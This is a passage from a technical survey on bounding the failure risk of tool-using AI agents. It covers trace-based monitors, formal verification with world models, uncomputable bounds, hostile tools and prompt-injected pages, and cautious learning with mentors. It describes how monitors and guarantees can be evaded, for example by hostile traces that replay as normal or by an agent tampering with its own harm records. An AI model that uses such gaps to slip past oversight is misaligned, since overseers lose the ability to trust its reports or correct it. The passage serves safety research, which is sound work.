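That is good evidence that agents' routines are regular, but it doesn't bound their risk. The failed runs in the datasets consist mostly of the same familiar moves, and fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance. Fitness also counts all steps equally, so a run with 99 routine steps and one unprecedented deletion can score 0.99. Dropping transitions seen only once makes sense when summarising routines, but it may remove the observation most important to a safety analysis.

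Merging by last activity also removes the history that defines many failures. An agent that reads a confidential file, searches the web and sends an email passes through the same "search" state as one that reads a public file first. When Cho and colleagues deleted a step from real traces, the machines accepted between 2% and 39% of the altered traces, depending on the dataset. A booking made without the user's confirmation is missing a step in the same way. Cho and colleagues also note that a hostile trace can replay successfully if it preserves the usual pairs of consecutive activities.

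The sample-size guarantee has a similar limit. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, about 693 independent traces are enough to observe every transition with 95% confidence, provided that each occurs in at least 1% of runs. If the rarest occurs in only one run in a million, the same formula requires about 6.9 million traces.

The machines are more useful for warnings. Classifiers given added information about each state, such as how often a run visits it and how surprising its transitions are, ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one up to 94% of the time. On the coding agent, a simpler monitor raised its alarm on average 32% of the way through a run. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84.3% of the runs failed.

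### World models with both kinds of uncertainty

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes making a model of the environment, or world model, a central part of an AI system's safety case. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The specification can allow a small probability of harm.

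The world model has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, as for a payment service's timeouts, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't, as for a stranger's next web page. For human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check each one. This is the open-choice treatment of merged states. They also want the world model to over-approximate the relevant effects where feasible, meaning it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

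Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers checked the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software for internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. According to one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

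In the proposal's defense, Martinez Suñe points out that it aims for a quantified risk, not a failure rate of zero. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a biologist could establish that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which doesn't require simulating a human body, but this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

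Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model itself gives a failure probability of p, the real one is at most

p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

At ε = 0.001, the allowance for error is 2.0% over 20 steps but 63.2% over 1,000. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (2011) develops a related simulation relation that holds only up to an accuracy ε. Like the earlier limits on risk per iteration, ε must hold after every possible history, so an error rate measured on ordinary runs is not enough against a hostile tool.

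They also reply, less convincingly, that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But a failure bound has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the world only well enough for one plan to work.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. He also complained that advocates restrict the method to well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. Ammann concedes that the method suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because natural language is too open. For an agent that reads web pages, a world model that allows any text at all is sound and easy to write, but it is hard to get a failure bound below 100%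 from it. Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when that model is wrong, though sometimes only after the damage is done.

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems because general ones were improving so quickly. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, reports that £18 million moved from that work to open-source tools for modelling and proof. The tools are still meant to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. ARIA's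 *Funded projects* lists a University of Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents as active.

The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. This focus brings the programme closer to its critics, since Dickson accepts proofs about software and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs. Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as one candidate. Verifying the firewall could rule out whole classes of intrusion, but it would not bound the chance that an agent behind it follows malicious instructions on a page that the firewall correctly lets through.

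## When a bound needs tools to be computable

Koohestani and colleagues assume that an agent's tools are computable, meaning that some algorithm could produce each reply, or at least the probability of each possible reply. Ordinary software meets this condition, even if it adds random noise with known odds. The assumption excludes devices that solve problems no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

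The paper's classification of agents "does not claim to bound the computational power of external oracles". It limits only what the agent can store and reuse between steps. Most failure bounds still hold if a tool is more powerful than the analyst assumed. The agent's own memory matters much more, because it determines whether anyone can calculate the bound.

### Three kinds of memory

Koohestani and colleagues illustrate their classification with an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500. It can search for flights, check a calendar and make a booking. They design it in three ways that differ only in what the agent can remember.

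An agent with bounded memory fills a fixed set of slots, such as destination, date and budget, each with a value from a fixed list. The set of possible traces is then regular, meaning that a finite-state machine can recognise it. The failure probability is computed from a finite Markov chain or MDP.

An agent with a stack keeps a pile of unfinished tasks and works only on the top one. If the user asks it to check the calendar before booking, it puts "check calendar" on top of "plan trip", removes it when done and returns to the trip. The pile can grow without limit. The possible traces are context-free, like correctly nested brackets, and the model is a probabilistic pushdown system, or a pushdown MDP if some choices are open.

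With unlimited read-write memory, the agent can write any number of notes and reread any of them. Its possible traces are recursively enumerable, which means that a program can list them so that each one eventually appears, but there may be no program that can identify every trace the agent cannot produce. Koohestani and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every recursively enumerable set of traces, some agent of this kind produces exactly that set. Such agents are therefore as hard to analyse as computer programs in general.

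### Which bounds need the assumption

Suppose a web server sends the web-reading agent ordinary or hostile pages for 20 iterations, and chooses them with a device that solves the halting problem. The server's strategy is still a finite table with one entry for each possible history, so an ordinary program could store the same table and send the same pages. The worst case already covers every such table, so the server cannot raise the risk above 64.2%.

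The same holds without a time limit if the model is a finite MDP and the tool observes its full state, because a fixed table with one action per state can then produce the worst case.

Requiring tools to be computable doesn't change the worst-case failure probability, even for an agent with unlimited memory, as long as each step has finitely many possible outcomes. Suppose some tool makes the agent fail with probability p. Every failure happens at a particular step, so for any ε > 0 there is a number N such that the agent fails within N steps with probability at least p − ε. A program can store the tool's replies for those N steps and return blank text afterwards. If the tool chooses at random, the program can store the most damaging choice instead. This program is a computable tool that makes the agent fail with probability at least p − ε.

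Statistical bounds don't need the assumption either. If the runs are independent and all have the same failure probability, the limit of 0.30% after 1,000 clean runs holds whether or not any algorithm could calculate that probability. An average-case bound needs probabilities, but upper limits on them can be enough, as with the 10% limit on hostile pages. Computability matters more for a program that has to learn how a tool behaves, since the program can use only hypotheses that it can compute with.

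Listing the possible traces does require computable tools, because the program that produces the list has to simulate the tool as well as the agent and its memory. Suppose a tool always answers correctly when the agent asks whether a program halts. The traces with the answer "runs forever" then name exactly the programs that never halt. If an algorithm could list those traces, anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program while watching for its name on the list. An analyst can make the list computable by allowing both answers to every question, but it will then include traces that never occur.

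The assumption can also matter when an attacker wants to prevent an event. For example, an agent with unlimited memory might be supposed to raise an alarm eventually, whatever a tool returns. The agent numbers all programs, and for each number i it requests a 0 or a 1 from the tool. It also runs program i on input i, and raises the alarm if the output matches the tool's answer. If the tool itself follows a program without randomness, some program e gives the same answers. The tool's answer for e then matches that program's output, so the agent eventually raises the alarm. A tool that could determine every program's output could always give a different answer, and the agent would never raise the alarm.

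### Unlimited memory and the halting problem

Even if every tool is computable, an agent with unlimited memory may have a failure probability that nobody can calculate. Let p_N be the probability that the agent fails within N steps. If an algorithm can calculate the probability of each outcome of each step, it can also calculate p_N by following every possible run for N steps and adding up the probabilities of those that fail. These values never fall as N grows, and they approach the true failure probability p:

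p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ … → p

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) uses this kind of sum for programs that toss coins. The sum gives lower bounds as close to the true value as anyone wants, but you can't tell from the calculation how close the current bound is.

No algorithm can supply matching upper limits for all agents. This is because, for any computer program Q, we can build an agent that simulates one step of Q per iteration and keeps Q's memory in a file. The agent deletes the user's folder if Q halts and does nothing harmful before then. Its failure probability is 1 if Q halts and 0 if Q runs forever.

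Suppose that an algorithm could produce upper limits that converge on the true failure probability of every agent. If Q runs forever, the algorithm would eventually print a number below 1, which would prove that Q never halts. If Q does halt, running it would show this. Running the algorithm alongside Q would therefore solve the halting problem, so the algorithm can't exist. The tool in this argument is a file store that returns exactly what the agent put into it, so neither randomness nor hostility causes the difficulty.

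Kaminski and Katoen prove that upper bounds are harder still. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not always decide whether a given number is strictly greater than the expected outcome of a coin-tossing program. An agent's failure probability is an expected outcome of this kind if failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

*Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) notes that if algorithms could list both the lower and the upper bounds on every expected outcome, every expected outcome would be a computable number. But an agent's failure probability can be uncomputable. Suppose an agent picks program number i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, runs it, and deletes the folder if the program halts. The i-th binary digit of its failure probability after the point is 1 if program i halts and 0 if it doesn't, and no algorithm can produce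 all of those digits.

These results rule out a method that works for every agent, but an analyst may still be able to bound the risk of a particular one. The simplest remedy is a step limit. If the agent must stop after N steps, its failure probability is p_N, which an algorithm can compute. A storage quota also works, even without a step limit, because it leaves only finitely many states. Koohestani and colleagues suggest both, along with timeouts and token limits. The calculation may still take far too long, because even a short free-form note has too many possible contents to list.

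An analyst can avoid a hard limit by proving that runs tend to end. If r_N is the probability that a run is still going after N steps without a failure, then

p_N ≤ p ≤ p_N + r_N

For example, suppose the web-reading agent finishes its task with probability 0.1 after each iteration without a leak, and every page is hostile. The two limits are 33.0% and 37.3% after 20 iterations, and 34.47% and 34.51% after 50. They converge to the exact value because r_N shrinks toward zero. Kaminski and Katoen show that deciding whether a program ends with probability 1 is also harder than the halting problem, so no algorithm can always determine whether r_N will shrink to zero.

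### Agents that split tasks into subtasks

A stack can also grow without limit, but because the agent reads only the top, the calculation is sometimes much easier. Suppose an agent that handles a task leaks a file with probability 0.01, finishes the task with probability 0.59, and splits it into two subtasks with probability 0.40. It handles each subtask in the same way, and a leak ends the run. Let s be the probability that a task and everything below it finish without a leak. Then

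s = 0.59 + 0.40·s²

because after a split both subtasks have to finish safely. As with the earlier loops of no fixed length, the smallest solution is the right one. It is about 0.954. Each task creates 0.8 subtasks on average, so the splitting eventually stops, and the probability of a leak is 4.6%.

*Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata* (Esparza, Kučera and Mayr, 2006) proves that failure probabilities can be bounded for pushdown systems without nondeterministic choices, even when there are infinitely many possible stacks. If a finite-state machine can recognise the stack contents that count as failures, an algorithm can decide whether the probability of reaching them exceeds a threshold. It can also compute lower and upper bounds on that probability that are as close together as the analyst wants.

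The exact probability may be irrational, as it is here: s = (1 − √0.056)/0.8. This makes it computationally hard to check the probability against a threshold. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that for recursive Markov chains, an equivalent model, this check is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, which had no known efficient algorithm at the time. Simple iteration can also converge very slowly. An agent that never leaks and splits half of its tasks will finish with probability 1, but 1,000 rounds of iteration starting from 0 give only about 0.998.

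Open choices don't always spoil the method. Suppose a hostile tool can present any task in a confusing form, in which the agent leaks with probability 0.02, finishes with probability 0.48 and splits the task with probability 0.50. The worst case satisfies

s = min{0.59 + 0.40·s², 0.48 + 0.50·s²}

The confusing form gives the smaller value for every s from 0 to 1. The solution is s = 0.8, so the worst-case leak probability is 20%. The chance of a leak per task has doubled, but the total risk has more than quadrupled because the agent also creates more subtasks.

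Etessami and Yannakakis show in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* that this works whenever a subtask can end in only one way, in models they call 1-exit recursive MDPs. The worst strategy needs neither the history nor the contents of the stack, and an algorithm can compare the worst-case probability with any threshold. With Alistair Stewart, they later showed how to approximate the probability in polynomial time.

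### When subtasks return different results

Subtasks usually return a result, such as "free" or "busy" for a calendar check, or "found", "sold out" or "too expensive" for a flight search. In a recursive MDP, each possible result is a separate exit, and the worst case can become impossible to compute when there are several exits.

Suppose an attacker controls the open choices and wants the main task to end with a particular result, and the attacker's best success probability is guaranteed to be either at least 1 − ε or at most ε. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can always tell which is true, even if the number of possible results stays below a limit that depends only on ε. According to *Qualitative Reachability in Stochastic BPA Games* (2010), emptying the stack is a special form of reaching a set of states, so the theorem covers a failure such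 as the main task returning "booked without confirmation".

The proof shows how a stack can make an attacker's full view of the system useless. A hostile tool keeps returning instructions to open another subtask, of type A or type B, and the agent puts each one on top of the stack. When the tool stops, the agent works back down the stack. At each level, the result from the level above and the type of the current subtask determine the probabilities of the next result.

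The tool therefore makes all its choices before the first random draw. It can see everything, but no random results exist yet when it chooses. This puts it in the same position as an attacker who writes a sequence of outputs in advance, and no algorithm can approximate the worst case for such an attacker. With two types of subtask and 46 possible results, no algorithm can always decide even whether the probability exceeds a given threshold.

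The table shows what an algorithm can do in general with the probability that the main task ends with a given result.

| Agent with a stack | Compare with a threshold | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| No open choices | Yes | Yes |
| Open choices, one result per subtask | Yes | Yes |
| Open choices, several results, attacker wants the given result | No | No |
| Open choices, several results, attacker wants to avoid it | No | Not ruled out by the proof |

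For some more complicated safety rules, no algorithm can approximate the highest probability that a run obeys the rule, even when each subtask has only one result. Etessami and Yannakakis construct a fixed rule of this kind about the order of events.

Koohestani and colleagues describe finite and pushdown models as "amenable to quantitative model checking". That is correct for finite models and for pushdown models in which every tool's reply has a known probability, but it is too strong for pushdown MDPs, which their construction produces when it leaves a tool's behaviour open. Their flight-booking agent with a stack is a pushdown MDP if its calendar check can return different results and the model leaves the choice between them open. An analyst might still find a bound for that agent by hand, but no program can do so for every agent of the same kind.

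Limiting the depth of the stack avoids the problem. With four kinds of subtask and at most ten on the stack, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks, and the model is an ordinary finite MDP. The agent itself has to enforce the limit. If the limit exists only in the model, the analyst must count every run that reaches it as a failure.

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) warn in *Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* that an arbitrary cut-off can radically change a model's behaviour. Suppose an agent with a budget of 5 units keeps making trades that gain or lose one unit with equal probability. If it never stops trading, it goes bankrupt with probability 1. An analyst who treats 10 units as a safe final state would put the risk at 50%.

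A budget like this is a counter, which is a stack with only one kind of symbol, so only its height matters. Brázdil and colleagues show that an algorithm can approximate, to any accuracy, the highest or lowest probability that the counter reaches zero, even when the model leaves some choices open. The algorithm works out from the model how high it has to count to reach that accuracy.

### When a tool becomes the agent's memory

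A tool that stores information may also give an agent more memory than its designer intended. A language model that can read only a limited amount of text, and always gives the same reply to the same prompt, is equivalent to a finite-state machine. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a dictionary, which stores text under names. With the dictionary, the model could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm if it has enough memory.

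In each cycle, a small program fetches a prompt from the dictionary and inserts the symbol at the current position. The language model outputs a few assignments, such as "write 1 here, move right, continue with instruction B", and the program carries them out by simple text matching. Fifteen instruction prompts are enough, one for each state of the Turing machine. Schuurmans did not retrain the language model. Adding a dictionary, an ordinary tool, moved the system from the class that is easiest to analyse to the hardest.

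*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the text-matching program did part of the computation, and proves that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine on its own if its output has no length limit. An analyst who counts only the tools that store data can therefore miss unlimited memory in the agent's growing output.

Not every store has this effect. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) distinguishes between stateless and stateful queries for an agent that can see only a limited context. A stateless query depends only on what the agent can currently see, and a limited context can produce only finitely many such queries. The agent can therefore reach only finitely many records, however large the database is. If each reply has a limited length, a finite memory could hold all the replies.

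With stateful queries, the store also tracks a position, so the agent can ask for "the next record" instead of writing an ever longer address. Viriyasuthee proves that an agent with a stack and this kind of retrieval can simulate any Turing machine. The stack holds the part of the machine's tape to the left of the current position, and the store holds the part to the right. Schuurmans's dictionary is similar because it stores a position number that can grow without limit.

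For example, if the flight-booking agent with fixed slots has a calendar where it can add notes indefinitely and step through them later, its memory is no longer bounded. Koohestani and colleagues count unrestricted file access as unlimited memory, and show that several bounded agents can together simulate a Turing machine if they share an unlimited store. An analyst therefore has to check every tool for storage, such as email drafts or comments on support tickets.

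A worst-case bound can still hold despite this mistake. If a finite model allows the calendar to give any possible reply at every step, it already covers a calendar that remembers everything, because memory does not let a scheduler raise the worst-case failure probability. This requires that the agent's reaction to each reply depends only on its slots. The bound may be too high, since an honest calendar would never give some of those replies.

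An average-case bound is more fragile. If the analyst gave each reply a fixed frequency, the calculation is wrong when replies depend on what the agent wrote earlier. Some failures can't be represented in a finite model. For example, if failure means booking a flight that is already in a calendar of unlimited size, no finite set of states can record which bookings are safe.

### Tools with limited computing power

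Computable tools can still be far more powerful than any real attacker. Suppose an agent makes a payment only if the request carries an approval token, a code that the bank computes from the payment details and a secret key. An attacker who has seen some genuine tokens could try every key until one reproduced them all, and then forge a token for any payment. A simple program could do this, so the attack is computable. But a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and at a billion billion guesses per second the search could take ten trillion years.

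A standard MDP takes no account of this time. If sending the correct token is one of the tool's options, some scheduler picks it at once, and the worst-case probability of an unauthorised payment is 100%. To give the token any credit, the analyst has to consider only attackers with a stated amount of computing power. The bound then has two parts:

Pr(failure) ≤ p_ideal + ε_forge

Here p_ideal is the worst-case failure probability in a model where nobody can forge a token, and ε_forge is the highest probability that an attacker with that much computing power forges one during the run. A program such as PRISM can calculate p_ideal if the model is finite. For the usual schemes, ε_forge rests on the unproven assumption that no forging method is much faster than the known ones. If somebody finds a faster method, ε_forge can rise sharply even though the agent and its tools haven't changed.

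The security of some tokens doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. Suppose the user gives the agent a random 128-bit number in advance, and the attacker never sees the number or anything computed from it. Each guess then succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the probability that at least one of 20 guesses succeeds is at most 20 × 2⁻¹²⁸. A digital signature lacks this property because anyone can check one with the public key, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passes.

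Neither kind of token helps if a hostile page can get the agent to use its own valid token for the attacker's payment. The attacker then doesn't need to forge a token, so the probability of this failure counts toward p_ideal.

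## Learning an unknown tool without risking catastrophe

When an operator connects an agent to a new tool, the operator may have no failure rates for it, no bounds on those rates and no recorded runs. The agent then has to learn how the tool behaves while using it. Learning programs usually try every option and repeat what works, which is unsafe if one of the options erases a database.

### Why trial and error gives no bound

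Suppose a storage service has two undocumented commands, A and B. One makes a backup and the other permanently erases everything, but the agent can't tell which is which from anything it can observe. If the agent picks A with probability p, it erases everything with probability p when A is the erasing command and 1 − p when B is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no way of choosing can guarantee a lower risk. The agent could refuse to use either command, but then it would never make a backup. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

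Most of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. It measures a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a good strategy, and usually guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. A regret of 1,000 over a million steps would be excellent for a program that chooses advertisements, but it could mean 1,000 deletions for an agent that can delete databases.

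Other results assume that somebody resets the environment after each attempt, or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Some definitions of regret compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent that has already erased everything then adds no further regret, because no action available to it would lead to a better outcome.

### A cautious bound from plausible hypotheses

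A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the tool and gives each a prior probability. After every observation it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. Each updated value is called a posterior probability.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a new tool, each with a prior of 50%. Under one the tool never does harm, and under the other each call does harm with probability 20%, independently of the rest. After n harmless calls, the posterior probability of the harmful hypothesis is

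0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

which is 9.7% after ten calls. Averaging over the two hypotheses puts the risk of the next call at 0.097 × 20%, or 1.9%. But if the tool is in fact harmful, the true risk is 20%, so 1.9% is not an upper bound.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the average with a maximum over the hypotheses that are still plausible. Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability, and keep each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action under consideration,

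true probability of harm ≤ largest probability of harm under any hypothesis kept

In the example, a δ of 5% requires an α below 2.5%, so take 2.4%.

| Harmless calls so far | Posterior of the harmful hypothesis | Average predicted risk of the next call | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 16 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 17 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0 |

Ten harmless calls don't change the cautious bound. It drops to zero at the seventeenth harmless call, when the harmful hypothesis falls below the cut-off. A bound of zero would be wrong if the tool were harmful, but a harmful tool gets through 17 calls without harm only 2.3% of the time, within the allowed 5%.

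The proof tracks the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. This probability can fall through bad luck, as when a harmful tool happens to behave well, but its reciprocal never rises on average when the true hypothesis generates the data. Ville's inequality then implies that the reciprocal has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis stays above δ times its prior, and the true hypothesis stays among those kept. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so a hypothesis can describe a tool that remembers earlier calls and adapts to them.

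The bound covers a single call, but an operator can extend it to a run. If the agent makes a call only when the cautious bound is at most C, the probability of any harm in N calls is at most δ + N·C. With δ at 5% and C at 0.1%, the probability of harm over 20 calls is at most 7%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations, which takes its bound from the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The bound holds only after some unknown number of observations. In the example, it would stay at 20% forever, because the product for the safe hypothesis is always zero. If the safe hypothesis allowed harm in 0.1% of calls, the bound would drop from 20% to 0.1% after 24 harmless calls.

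Neither version makes it safe to collect the data. A harmful tool has a 97.7% chance of doing harm at least once in 17 calls. If the operator blocks every call whose bound is above 1%, the agent never makes its first call, so it learns nothing. The data has to come from elsewhere, such as a test copy of the tool or calls that a person makes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game of up to 25 rounds with ten options, where any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of options that exploded half of the time. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per round, since a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion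 during the game.

The data must also record harm correctly, which they don't if a tool reports success after losing a file. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another when the record shows harm. While the recording works, both predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both will probably stay among the hypotheses kept until the recording first fails. If the correct hypothesis counts tampering with the record as harm, an AI system could avoid the first instance of tampering.

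### When the tool fits none of the hypotheses

These guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the tool's true behaviour is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose the tool in the example is hostile and programmed to behave well for 20 calls, then do harm on every call after that. After 20 harmless calls the cautious bound is zero, but the next call is certain to do harm. The harm rules out the "never harmful" hypothesis, so the bound rises to 20%. It stays there however many harmful calls follow, because no hypothesis on the list gives a higher figure.

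Ordinary faults can cause the same problem. If the only two hypotheses are harm rates of 0.1% and 20% and the true rate is 2%, the posterior settles on 0.1%, because the data are more likely under that hypothesis. The bound is then too low by a factor of 20. The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the two hypotheses are equal biases toward heads and toward tails. The learner becomes almost certain of each in turn, infinitely often.

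Allowing every rate from 0 to 100% doesn't solve this, because a tool need not have a fixed rate. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a sequence whose phases double in length. A tool that followed this pattern would give one correct answer, then two wrong ones, four correct, eight wrong, and so on. At the start of each long run of wrong answers, a learner that assumes a fixed rate puts the chance of a correct answer at about two thirds.

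### Allowing every computable tool

A learner could instead consider every behaviour that a computer program could produce. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) suggest the class of all environments whose outcome probabilities some program can approximate from below. They consider realizability "innocuous" for a class this large. A universal prior gives every program some weight, typically 2^−ℓ for a program ℓ bits long, so simpler behaviours start with higher probability.

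The assumption is that some such program, with a supply of random bits, describes the tool and everything that influences it, including the people who run it. Most scientists would probably accept this for the physical world. The prior weights are a bigger practical problem. If the shortest program that describes a tool is 1,000 bits long, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The cautious bound then needs an α below 10⁻³⁰², so the agent has to take almost every conceivable hypothesis seriously.

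Before every call, at least one of those hypotheses predicts disaster. An example is the program that currently predicts the tool best, with an added instruction that makes the next call a disaster. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the new program starts with about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original's weight, and this ratio holds because the two have made identical predictions so far. That is far above the cut-off, so the cautious bound is 100% even after a billion harmless calls. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

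Nobody can calculate a universal posterior exactly, either. A computer can keep adding up the weight of the programs that match the data, but because of the halting problem, it can't determine how much weight is still missing. Similarly, it can't determine how close its estimate is to the failure probability of an agent with unlimited memory.

Limiting the programs' running time and memory removes the halting problem, but then the true tool must respect the same limits. The calculation is still infeasible, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ candidate programs of at most 100 bits. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior. The bound would then have to account for the network's errors, and the researchers don't yet know how to correct for them.

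### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter make the alarming hypotheses useful by adding a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can choose an action when the agent asks. Their agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 99.99%. It then finds the lowest expected reward that each strategy has under any of these models, and follows the strategy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

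The agent also estimates the reward that the mentor might earn, using a randomly drawn model of the world and a randomly drawn model of the mentor. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if every strategy has a pessimistic value of zero.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent sending a confidential file to a stranger. The main safety theorem bounds the probability that the agent is ever the one to cause E for the first time:

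Pr(agent causes E before it has ever happened) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here μ is the true environment, μ_E is a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it does not grow with the number of steps.

The proof works because nothing observed before E can distinguish the true model μ from its copy μ_E. The posterior of μ_E therefore stays a fixed fraction of the posterior of μ, which rarely falls far, as in the argument by Bengio and colleagues. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. Nobody has to think of E in advance or describe it to the agent.

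The theorem requires the class to contain the true environment and, for every event the theorem is meant to cover, a copy such as μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including all models within some limit on time and memory. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, limiting the lifetime risk to 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. With a universal prior, w(μ_E) could be smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰, which would require β to be far closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period in which the mentor makes every choice can raise the weight of the true environment considerably.

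The theorem covers an event only if it has never happened before. If the mentor once sends a confidential file by mistake, the theorem no longer covers later leaks of the same kind. The history and the agent's next action must also determine whether the event occurs. When the harm depends on how a tool responds, the theorem can cover making a risky kind of call, but it doesn't stop a tool from doing damage in response to a call that looked ordinary.

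In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to prefer the one with the higher reward. But there is no limit on how long this takes. The agent's calculations are also intractable for all but very simple classes of models, so Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

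### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A mentor can also make learning safe without Bayesian calculations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that receives an input xₜ at each step and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action a has a payoff μₜ(xₜ, a), the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The probability of surviving all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

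The main assumption is local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

So an action that the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe as the right action in a similar situation.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are cases in which the mentor always survives but the agent's survival probability approaches zero. Suppose L = 1 and there are a million inputs, each a random number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time, or at least 450,000 times. Local generalization limits the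 average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess to one in 40,000, but after 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's survival probability is only about 0.001%.

The proof relies on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. A second theorem shows that both the regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero if the policy belongs to a known class that is simple in one of two senses:

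- **Finite Littlestone dimension.** This limits how many mistakes an opponent can force on a good learner, even by choosing every input.
- **Finite VC dimension with smooth inputs.** VC dimension is a weaker measure of a class's complexity. The opponent may choose only a distribution for each input, and can't concentrate it too heavily on particular inputs.

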